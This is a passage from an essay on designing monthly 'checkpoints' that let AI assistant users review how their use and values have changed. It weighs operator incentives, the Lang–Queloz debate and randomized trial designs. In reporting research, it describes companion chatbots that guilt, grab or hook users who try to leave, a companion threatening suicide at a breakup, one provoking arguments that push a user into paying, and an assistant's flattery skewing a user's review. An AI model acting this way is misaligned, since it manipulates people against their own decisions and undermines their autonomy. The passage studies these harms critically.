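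Joan could make that choice when she writes her January note. She might decide that if she ignores a checkpoint and two warnings, her reading suggestions will stop for two weeks but her conversations will continue. She could reverse this at any time with one tap. Her record for that month should read "no answer" rather than "Carry on", because she never made that decision. The next checkpoint should show her how many checkpoints she has missed.

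## Deciding who runs the checkpoint

Someone has to write Joan's questions, keep her record and carry out what she decides. The company that sells her the assistant could do all three, and only it can change the assistant's settings. But the questions could come from the company's fixed form, the assistant in conversation, a separate tool such as a second AI, another person, or Joan herself as she goes through her written record.

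| Who asks | Evidence | Incentive | Cost | Risk to privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator, with a fixed form | Every session and setting, but little of her life elsewhere | Gains if she keeps subscribing | Very low | Her answers add a sensitive record to what it already holds |
| The assistant, in conversation | The same, plus her replies to follow-up questions | The operator's, along with any habit of pleasing users | Low | She may disclose much more than on a form |
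| A separate tool or second AI | Only what she gives it | Depends on who pays for it | Low, perhaps a second subscription | Another company learns about her |
| Another person | What they have seen of her, and what she shows them | A friend may miss her; a paid adviser may want more appointments | High, in time or money | They may learn things she told only the assistant |
| Joan, with a written record | Her memory, her note and her table | She may prefer not to find a problem | A few minutes a month | Lowest, if she keeps the record herself |

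The two candidates with the most information about Joan's use both belong to the company that loses money if she leaves. Only Joan has seen both her conversations and the rest of her life, but her memory is unreliable.

### What the operator gains when people carry on

Suppose an operator has a million subscribers who each pay $20 a month. If a checkpoint led 3% of them to cancel, the operator would lose $7.2 million a year. Even if nobody there wants a bad checkpoint, a product team that tests two versions of the screen and keeps the one that loses fewer subscribers will tend to choose a screen that favours "Carry on".

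OpenAI described its incentives when it introduced ChatGPT's break reminders. It said it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people do what they came for. It added that less time in the product is often a sign of success. But it also said it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and that it expects those it helps to subscribe "for the long haul".

This gives OpenAI less reason to prolong a session, but Joan's sessions were never long. She comes back four times a day, so her year was a success in terms of return visits. Milton and colleagues also linked frequent use to feeling dependent. People may return because the product is useful or because they rely on it more than they would like, and they pay the same subscription fee in either case.

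Operators' incentives differ. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* explains that the company earns its revenue from business contracts and paid subscriptions, and has chosen not to put advertising in Claude. A company that sells advertising earns more when people use its product for longer, whereas heavier use by a flat-fee subscriber mostly adds to the company's costs. Both kinds of company still lose a customer if Joan cancels.

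A review of someone's use can also promote the product. The Next Web's *Claude can now tell you that you use Claude too much* (2026) reports TechCrunch's argument that Anthropic's Reflect is "quietly selling you on AI". Seeing a summary of everything Claude has done for them may make people feel it is indispensable, and the suggestion to start a Project, a shared workspace for related chats, makes it harder to switch to a rival. TechCrunch compared Reflect to Gmail Meter, a 2012 statistics tool that also showed people how central Gmail had become to their lives.

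Ryn Linthicum, Anthropic's head of wellbeing policy, said the company meant to improve how people use Claude without encouraging them to spend more time with it. At launch, Reflect did not show total time because, Linthicum said, the team "didn't want to maximise" it. That is a good reason not to make total time a target, but a company can still maximise a number it hides from users, and someone who wants to cut down needs to see it. Anthropic planned to add the figure later. The company also says it uses the information in a reflection for nothing else and consulted outside specialists in digital wellbeing. Neither the criticism nor the reply included figures on whether people use Claude more or less after a review.

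### Companions that resist a goodbye

A person who chooses to use a companion less has to end conversations that might otherwise continue, and some companions make this difficult. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model play a user on six popular apps, 200 times on each. The model said goodbye after four exchanges, and the researchers recorded the app's reply. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used guilt, pressure or a similar tactic to keep the user there, with rates from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did, so a companion app can evidently work without these tactics.

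The researchers then tested whether these tactics work. In an experiment, 1,161 participants each talked to a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Jessie gave one of six randomly chosen replies, after which participants could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Further messages, on average | Further time, on average |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
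| It wants to say "one more thing" before the user goes | 3.60 | 98 seconds |
| It grabs the user by the arm and refuses to let them go | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| It complains that the user has not answered it | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| It objects that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| It says it exists only for the user and needs them | 0.93 | 42 seconds |

Curiosity helped explain why "one more thing" kept people talking, and anger explained some of the extra messages after all five manipulative replies. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had written back after one of these replies. In about three-quarters, the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they answered politely, as if just leaving would be rude. In another experiment with 1,160 people, "one more thing" worked as well after a five-minute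 conversation as after a 15-minute one, so its effect doesn't seem to depend on a long attachment.

Companies might avoid these tactics if customers punished them, but customers may not punish the most effective one, the "one more thing" reply. When 1,137 people judged the same replies from an invented company, the grabbing and needy replies made them more inclined to quit the app and warn others about it. The "one more thing" reply had neither effect, although people still rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye.

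These delays were short, and the participants were paid to talk to a chatbot that was new to them. If each of Joan's 1,460 goodbyes took the same 82 extra seconds, she would lose about 33 hours a year, but she would probably learn to ignore the trick. The experiments also don't show that one sentence could make someone reverse a considered decision to use an assistant less.

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) offers some evidence about longer relationships. It draws on interviews with 16 people who had begun a romance with an AI companion as young adults, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. Six of the relationships had ended. One woman had decided to delete Replika after an exam, but its response to her farewell "made me second-guess everything". A character on Character.AI threatened to kill itself when another woman wanted to break up with it. A third participant's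 companion started arguments that used up her free messages, so she had to pay to make peace.

The suicide threat came from a character that a user had modelled on a mentally ill figure in a book, so it may reflect the role more than any plan to keep customers. The paid reconciliations are closer to a commercial tactic. The study had only 16 participants, some of whom the researchers approached because they had posted publicly about their companions, so it cannot show how common either experience is.

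New York's governor signed a law on 28 October 2026 that bans companion chatbots from using 12 "unsafe" features with people under 18. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the Associated Press reports that the state attorney general can sue developers who break it, with penalties that include shutting the chatbot down. *New York's AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the features, and none of them mentions farewells. A companion that says it needs the user would probably break the bans on emotional appeals and on implying a relationship. Saying "One more thing" might count as putting engagement ahead of safety protections, but a regulator or court would have to decide that. Washington's law addresses farewells more directly, but also only for minors, so neither state's rules on this would protect Joan.

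The New York law could also restrict checkpoints. It bars a companion from raising emotional subjects beyond what the user asked about, and from drawing on personal or health details from an earlier session. An assistant that led a 16-year-old through a review of the past year would risk doing both. For users of that age in New York, it seems safer to run the checkpoint with a plain form or another person than with the AI.

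### The case for letting the AI ask

For adults, the assistant has advantages. It may have a year of Joan's conversations, and it is available whenever she is ready. Unlike a form, it can also follow up on her answers. If she writes that talking to it was "just easier", the assistant can ask why, and whether that was already true in January.

Lang gives an example of questions that depend on a person's history. When someone says they have given up a moral view because it is too demanding, the adviser asks whether their beliefs have seemed that way before, whether they lived up to them then, and what makes this time different. No fixed form could anticipate the right questions for everyone. The interviews by Chopra and colleagues also show that an AI can hold structured conversations with thousands of people. Some people may be franker with an AI than with a person, as the 2014 interview experiment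 suggested.

An AI might ask better questions, but not every AI will. According to Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions*, a good adviser would consider whether the person should involve more people or look for more information. Current models often went straight to a detailed analysis instead of recognising that they lacked the context for one. An AI that did this at Joan's checkpoint would analyse her year before she had described it.

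### When the AI may have caused the change

If the assistant that praised Ben's bluntness also led his review, its habit of flattering him would affect which examples it chose, how it worded the questions and how it responded to his answers. This would happen even if the assistant had no intention of protecting itself. Its long memory could not correct the problem, because that memory contains only what Ben and the assistant have told each other.

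Lang calls the general danger the Interference Problem. People tend to defer to machines more than they should, perhaps even about their own values. A person could accept a false description of themselves and then change to match it. Lang expects the risk to be greatest for people who consult an AI constantly, are easily influenced and have few other people to talk to. A checkpoint run by the assistant is therefore riskiest for some of the people who most need one.

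Pursuit's *When AI seems to know you better than you know yourself*, an essay from the University of Melbourne, describes how its author accepted an AI's portrait "without question". The portrait was accurate, but the author had done none of the work that usually produces self-knowledge. This matters at a checkpoint even when the AI is right, because a person who simply accepts a correct account of their year has not weighed it.

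Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reflective Agency*, found a similar tension in AI journaling apps. After analysing the features of six apps and exploring how users responded to them, they concluded that too much automation "can erode agency", meaning people's capacity to make sense of their own experience. Their design principles include letting the person start the reflection, leaving some room for ambiguity, and being open about the AI's part in it. This kind of evidence can show that a risk exists, but not how large it is. It suggests that Joan should write her own account first, and that the AI should ask about it without supplying a finished interpretation.

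### Lang and Queloz on power

The philosopher Matthieu Queloz (2025), in *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas*, objected to Lang's personalised adviser on political grounds. He drew on Judith Shklar's "liberalism of fear", which puts preventing the worst abuses of power ahead of achieving the greatest good. He worried that someone with power over users could manipulate them through the adviser. Lang had proposed requiring both user and adviser to give reasons, but Queloz replied that this does not make them equals, because the adviser can always tell users that they felt differently on "132 prior occasions". Even when it is wrong about what they value, its recall gives it an authority that is hard to resist.

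Lang (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, agrees that such evidence is hard to resist and thinks it should be. If equally strong evidence that someone's present view was out of character came from 30 of their closest friends and relatives, or from their own journal, they should take it seriously too.

The comparison holds only if the evidence is equally independent and easy to check. Thirty friends have seen Joan in different places, and most had no part in forming the view they describe. The assistant's 132 occasions all come from conversations it took part in. They would make up only about one in 11 of her sessions, and she would need to know how many of the others pointed the opposite way. A journal is a better model because she can read the entries before and after a quoted one. An adviser could come closer to this by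 showing her every relevant passage with its date and letting her search for others.

Lang argues that outsiders would have little means of manipulating a properly built adviser, because it would take in information only from its user. They could influence it only through a few basic assumptions, such as how logic works and how values change. But he concedes that it would be hard to verify that a company had not built a "Trojan horse" for someone else's values. Joan has this problem with her operator, which builds the adviser and also profits from her subscription.

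Queloz also fears that personalised advice turns injustices into personal self-improvement projects. If Joan's employer had lengthened her shifts, for example, a checkpoint might treat her missed dinners as a lapse in her values when she should be complaining to her manager. Lang replies that this depends on the user, since a politically minded person could use the same adviser to become more politically aware.

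Queloz proposes three constraints. Preventing domination should take priority, the public should be able to contest the norms that advisers follow, and some civic burdens should not be open to personalisation. Lang accepts the first and supports the second, with reservations about how far democratic control should go, but he rejects building in civic commitments that a user doesn't share. An operator could apply the second constraint to checkpoints with little effort by publishing the checkpoint questions and the instructions it gives its AI.

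### Workable divisions of labour

In the simplest arrangement, the operator supplies the record and Joan asks the questions. Each month, the operator could send her a file with the number and length of her sessions and the features she has switched on, without a summary or suggestions. She would add the figures to her own table, answer the five questions in a document the operator can't see, and change her settings if she wanted to. This costs almost nothing to run, but nobody will notice if she gives herself easy answers or stops partway through the year.

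A second AI could ask the follow-up questions. The Scholarly Kitchen's *When Your AI Knows You Too Well* (2026) recommends a similar separation for research, where one model or conversation develops an argument and others criticise and check it. The checker should not inherit the first one's reasoning and preferences, so renaming the same assistant would not be enough. Joan could give the second AI her January note and her table, but not her chats or her assistant's account of her year.

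The same article advises people to ask a question before revealing which answer they favour, then to reveal it and ask whether the analysis changes. Joan could get the second AI's questions before telling it that she is happy with her year. If it immediately became more reassuring, she should give its reassurance little weight. The two systems may share tendencies even if different companies make them. A rival company might also want her to switch, so a company that charges a small fixed fee, or a charity, would have less reason to steer her.

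Bringing in another person every month would be expensive. At half an hour a month each, a million users would need 6 million hours a year, or the work of about 3,500 full-time staff. A yearly conversation with a friend is more realistic. Joan could ring Ruth, read out the January and December columns of her table, and ask whether her explanation matches what Ruth has seen. Ruth would not need to see any of the chats, and Joan would still make the decision.

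The operator has to act on the user's answer, whoever asks the questions. It should apply the change at once and keep the assistant from arguing with it, then or in later conversations. Chen and Hiniker similarly recommend that companions let people leave and accept the end of a relationship "with grace". If Joan asks for a limit of two sessions a day, the assistant only has to tell her when the limit starts.

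## Testing whether a checkpoint works

Researchers can't tell from the operator's log whether Joan reconsidered her year or pressed a button without thinking. They would have to compare her with users who saw a different screen or none, and later ask all of them what they think of how they have changed.

No published randomised trial appears to have tested a scheduled review of values among people who use AI. There is also little strong evidence for the repeated disclosures that several states require, and researchers in MSUToday (2026) urged caution about these reminders for that reason.

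### The nearest studies

People can answer the same question differently when asked again later. For *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot conversation when it ends, and again when they seem to have acted on it. If someone asks for holiday ideas and later gets a booking confirmation, the extension asks whether they would now rate the advice differently. Eight people used it for two weeks and gave second ratings for 71 of 182 conversations. When they revised their trust in the advice, they mostly lowered it, often after checking other sources. But the study was tiny, had no control group, and asked people to judge the advice rather than changes in themselves.

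A better model for a trial is *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné, 2026), in which 517 working adults each set three career goals for the coming month. One group only typed in their goals, another first answered five written questions, and a third talked to an AI coach. Two weeks later, the groups' average progress on a seven-point scale was 3.02, 3.34 and 3.45. Only the difference between the AI coach group and the group that just typed in their goals was statistically significant.

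People who talked to the AI coach also felt more accountable than those who wrote their answers. That may help someone pursue a goal they have chosen, but at a checkpoint it could lead Joan to change course because she thinks the AI expects it. The analysis left out people who failed attention checks or did not return, so it covered only 62.5% of those assigned to a group. A checkpoint trial can't leave out inattentive people, since they are the most likely to dismiss the screen.

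Other trials have varied how people use AI, but not whether they review that use. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Beforehand, they said whether they would choose an AI or a human to talk to about personal issues. Their preferences shifted even when they had not chosen AI support. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who used Replika with people who played word games. The researchers asked only at the end for permission to read the Replika chats, because people might have talked differently if they had expected someone to read them.

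Large trials are feasible. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, describes a four-week chatbot experiment with more than 12,000 French adults. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) offered a three-arm study to 5,960 adults inside Google's health app. Tracking people for long enough is harder. *Boosting metacognition in entangled human-AI interaction to navigate cognitive-behavioral drift* (2026) argues that drift happens in such small steps that studies at a single point in time will often miss it.

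### Six measures and how they mislead

The table ranks six possible measures from least to most informative. Any of them can make a checkpoint look better or worse than it is.

| Measure | How a good checkpoint could look bad | How a bad checkpoint could look good |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal rate | Joan thought about her year last week and closes the screen | The screen has no way to close it |
| Time to answer | Joan already knows her answer | She leaves the screen open while she makes tea |
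| Variety of answers | People with steady lives answer the same way every month | Bored people press a different button each time |
| Settings changed | Joan leaves the settings alone but rings Dan | The operator selects "change" in advance |
| Behaviour weeks later | Joan thinks hard and decides to carry on | Her use falls because she is on holiday |
| Endorsement in a later independent interview | Joan has forgotten what she objected to | She defends whatever she chose at the checkpoint |

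Dismissal rates are hard to interpret, as research on hospital software shows. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of the alerts that doctors see when they prescribe drugs. The average override rate ranged from 46% to 96% across studies, and expert reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of those overrides to be appropriate. Doctors most often explained that they would monitor the patient, or that the patient had tolerated the drug before. A high dismissal rate may therefore mean that doctors are careless, or that the software is warning them about things they have already considered.

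The time people take is also easy to inflate. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, had 24 people try six ways of making a chatbot slower or more demanding. One made them hold down four keys at once to read a reply, and another made them draft their own answer before seeing the chatbot's. All six increased the time people took, their workload and their sense that the writing was their own, but the effects on memory varied. The extra effort helped when people spent it on the task, but got in the way when they spent it on operating the interface. If Joan takes a long time to read a checkpoint, it may only be because the checkpoint is awkward to read.

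A changed setting is more informative than an approving answer on screen because it has an effect, and behaviour weeks later shows whether the change lasted. But neither shows whether the person had a reason for the change. An interviewer can later ask for that reason, so interviews rank highest, although someone whose standards have drifted may give an interviewer the same approving answer they gave on screen.

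### When people feel an effect that the data don't show

Operators often just ask users whether a feature helped. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) warn in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* against treating satisfaction or confidence as a substitute for good judgment. In one experiment they reviewed, people found an AI search tool more satisfying than ordinary search even when it led them to less accurate decisions.

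*Usage Breaker Results* reports a similar gap for Usage Breaker, a feature of the phone home-screen app Niagara Launcher meant to reduce unwanted phone use. In the company's own data, average use of unwanted apps fell from 1 hour 40 minutes a day in the month before people switched the feature on to 1 hour 34 minutes in the month after. The fall was not statistically significant, and people who never used the feature cut their use by a similar amount.

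Even so, 91% of users still had the feature on at the end, and 49% said it had made them more mindful and intentional. The company also reports a moderate to strong effect on awareness for 75% of users, but this includes anyone who gave a score of at least 3 on a scale from 1 to 6, and 3 is below the midpoint. The typical user, however, reported no change in unwanted use. Users may have become more aware and decided to carry on, which would be a good result for a checkpoint, or they may have rated the feature generously because they liked it. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

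People's earlier statements about themselves can also be less useful than what they do. In *Restoring Engagement in Digital Self-Control Tools Using Nudge Reconfiguration Prompts*, Peña-Albert, Ingram and colleagues (2026) studied Detox, an iPhone app that can briefly block other apps after long uninterrupted use. From 252 users who had switched this block off, or had set the limit so high that it should never have taken effect, the researchers randomly chose 138 to see a single prompt suggesting a ten-minute limit, and 63 (46%) accepted.

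Before the prompt, people who later accepted had set limits about 22% shorter than those who refused, and they were less likely to choose "Chill" as their goal for the day (16% of the time, compared with 26%). People's answers when they installed the app, about their screen-time goals and how often they regretted scrolling, did not distinguish the two groups, perhaps partly because some of those answers were months old by then.

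Among those who accepted, the share who reached their limit and triggered the block on an average day rose from 30% to 59%. In the control group, it fell from 39% to 31%. Peña-Albert and colleagues estimated the effect at 36 percentage points, but this compares people who chose to accept with a control group that includes people who would have refused. Among everyone who saw the prompt, the share rose from about 28% to 36%, so the effect was about 16 points relative to the control group. Two of the researchers had built the app.

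The effect began to fade after about two weeks and was gone after a month. The study also measured how often the block was triggered, which happens only after someone has scrolled for long enough, so it doesn't show that anyone scrolled less. If a checkpoint study stopped after a week, a similar temporary effect could look like a lasting success.

### The test on 1,000 users

Unlike in the example of Checkpoints A and B, an operator can't sort its users in advance, but it can use interviews to sort them afterwards. Suppose 1,000 people see a checkpoint at the end of a year. Some weeks later, an interviewer who doesn't work for the operator, and doesn't know what anyone chose, asks them about the changes they went through before the checkpoint. Two hundred people reject their change and 800 accept it. The table compares two new examples, Checkpoints C and D, each tested on a group like this.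 "Revised" means the person chose to change something at the checkpoint.

| | Revised, among the 200 who reject their change | Revised, among the 800 who accept it | Total revisions | First rate divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint C | 30 (15%) | 40 (5%) | 70 | 3 |
| Checkpoint D | 20 (10%) | 80 (10%) | 100 | 1 |

A team that counted revisions would choose Checkpoint D, but the two groups were equally likely to revise there, as they were at Checkpoint A. The operator could have got the same result by picking 100 people at random. At Checkpoint C, people who rejected their change were three times as likely to revise, although 170 of the 200 still carried on.

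With groups of this size, C's ten-point difference has a margin of error of about five points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. D's difference of zero has a similar margin, so D might discriminate too slightly for the test to detect.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, used a ratio like the one in the last column to study how people take advice from AI. They had 400 people answer difficult questions, read advice from an AI and then answer again. They divided the rate at which people followed good advice by the rate for bad advice, so 1 meant people followed both equally often. They tested adding a disclaimer, highlighting uncertain words, and leaving people to work out the final answer themselves. These changes generally made people follow less bad advice, but often less good advice too. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio, and only on logic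 questions, not when people estimated the number of beans in a jar.

Researchers who teach people to spot misinformation have argued over the same distinction. Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* describes earlier analyses which found that this training made people more sceptical of everything but no better at telling true stories from false ones. Supporters of the training then pooled 33 of their experiments and found that it did help people tell the difference. A more recent trial, *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), had a result more like Checkpoint C's. On a seven-point scale, people given a full briefing rated false claims 2.80 for believability, compared with 3.03 for people given none, while both groups rated true claims at about 5.1.

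Some users would change their settings without any checkpoint, so the test needs a comparison group. Suppose that 5% of those who reject their change (10 people) and 3% of those who accept it (24 people) would have revised anyway. Checkpoint C then adds 20 revisions among those who reject their change and 16 among those who accept it. Checkpoint D adds 10 and 56, so most of its effect is on people who had nothing they wanted to correct.

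The interview will sometimes put people in the wrong group. Suppose it wrongly records 50 of the 200 as accepting their change and 50 of the 800 as rejecting it. If these mistakes are unrelated to what people chose at the checkpoint, C's ratio falls from 3 to about 2.2, while D's stays at 1. Random mistakes therefore make a good checkpoint look weaker but don't make a useless one look good.

Mistakes linked to people's choices are more dangerous. Someone who pressed "change" by accident might later invent an objection to justify it, which would make D look better than it is. The interviewer should therefore ask about the year first and the checkpoint second. If far more people reject their change after one version of the checkpoint than after another, the checkpoint itself has probably affected the interviews.

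*Deflecting the Value Compass* reports a short-lived shift in values, so the interview shouldn't come straight after a session with the assistant. The paper also cites research showing that asking people about their values can change those values. Monthly interviews would therefore act as checkpoints for the comparison group, so one interview at the end is safer.

### A trial with four arms

A trial should separate the effects of stopping, being asked a question and seeing an old record. This requires randomly assigning users to four groups, or arms.

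| Arm | What users see each month | What a comparison with the arm above it measures |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | The assistant as usual | |
| Pause only | A blank wait, then the options | The effect of stopping and being offered options |
| Question only | The questions, then the options | The effect of being asked |
| Question and baseline record | The questions, then the user's January note and figures, then the options | The effect of seeing the record |

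Everyone should write a note in January, because writing it could change people even if they never see it again. The last three arms should offer the same options, buttons and default. Otherwise, an effect of a button could be mistaken for an effect of the question. In the one sec experiment, the button reduced viewing and the message did not. The pause should last about as long as people usually take to answer the questions. Schimpf and colleagues similarly had people spend at least 20 minutes on the written questions, because conversations with the AI coach averaged about 22 minutes.

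The number of users depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. Suppose 3% of users change a relevant setting without a prompt, and a checkpoint raises this to 5%. If *p* is the lower share and *q* the higher one, each arm needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*q* − *p*)²

users. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% if the checkpoint has no effect, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. With these figures, *n* is about 1,500, or 6,000 people in all four arms. Detecting a rise from 3% to 4% would take about 5,300 per arm. Comparing each arm with the one above it also means three comparisons, and a strict correction for the extra chances of a false alarm raises 1,500 to about 2,000.

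The researchers should count everyone they assigned, including people who close every screen or stop using the assistant. The operator logs settings, so these are easy to collect for everyone, but interviews are harder. *AI and My Values* (2026) used two-hour interviews to discuss how an AI had portrayed people's values after weeks of chatting. At that length, 6,000 interviews would take 12,000 hours. The researchers could save most of that time by interviewing everyone who changed a setting and a random sample of everyone else, then weighting the answers to represent the whole group. The interviewers still shouldn't know who had changed what.

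The trial should run for 12 monthly rounds, because the first checkpoint will have the advantage of being new. If fewer people change their settings each month, they may be getting used to the checkpoint, or the people who most wanted a change may already have made it. To separate these explanations, the researchers could start the checkpoint six months late for a random half of each prompted arm. In July, they could compare people seeing their seventh checkpoint with people seeing their first. They would need more users, since each half would have only about 750.

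They could also swap the positions of "Carry on" and "Change something" at random every month. If people increasingly choose whichever button is on the left, they are answering from habit, even if the overall results look steady.

### Warning signs in live use

An operator that introduces a checkpoint after a trial won't be able to interview every user, but it can watch for signs that the checkpoint has stopped working:

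- People's answers depend on where the buttons are.
- The typical response time falls below the time it takes to read the question.
- People whose records have changed a great deal since January revise no more often than people whose records have hardly changed.
- Many people change a setting and reverse it within a few days.
- People who chose "Carry on" later say that they never wanted the change.
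- The operator judges the checkpoint by its publicity, as TikTok did with its time prompt.

None of these is proof. Someone may reverse a setting for a good reason, such as having tried it and disliked it. A large change in Joan's record may also have nothing to do with the assistant, for example if Ruth moves abroad.

To check for later regret, an operator could look for the signs that Sharma and colleagues used in their study of conversations with Claude. These included users saying that a value they had adopted "didn't sit right" and blaming the AI's influence, or feeling alienated from decisions they had made under that influence. The researchers didn't count general moral confusion or regret that people blamed on something else. Finding these signs means searching private conversations, so the operator should ask permission. The search will also miss many people who regret a change but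 never tell the assistant.

### Harms to track

A checkpoint could distress isolated users, as Laestadius and Campos-Castillo feared disclosure reminders might. A short survey in every arm would show whether distress is more common among people who see checkpoints. The researchers should decide before the trial how large a difference would make them stop an arm, and someone outside the company should check the figures each month.

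People may also abandon the assistant or switch the checkpoint off. The researchers need to find out what happened to those who left, because the operator's figures count very different outcomes as cancellations. Someone who cancels may ring a friend instead, move to a companion app with no checkpoint, or lose their only source of support.

Operators are least likely to notice the harm when a checkpoint pressures someone into giving up a welcome change. Tomás might stop praying because the screen keeps showing him what he wrote as a non-believer, and the operator would record that as a successful revision. At Checkpoint C, 40 of the 70 people who revised had accepted their change in the interview. Some may have been happy with a small adjustment, but others may have given up something they valued. The interviewer should therefore ask people who revised whether they miss what they gave up,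 and people who carried on whether they regret it.

Rare harms may not appear in a trial. If 1,500 people see a checkpoint and none of them suffers serious distress, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 500, or 2,000 people for an operator with a million users. The operator should therefore keep tracking harm after the trial and compare users who see the checkpoint with a small random group who still don't.
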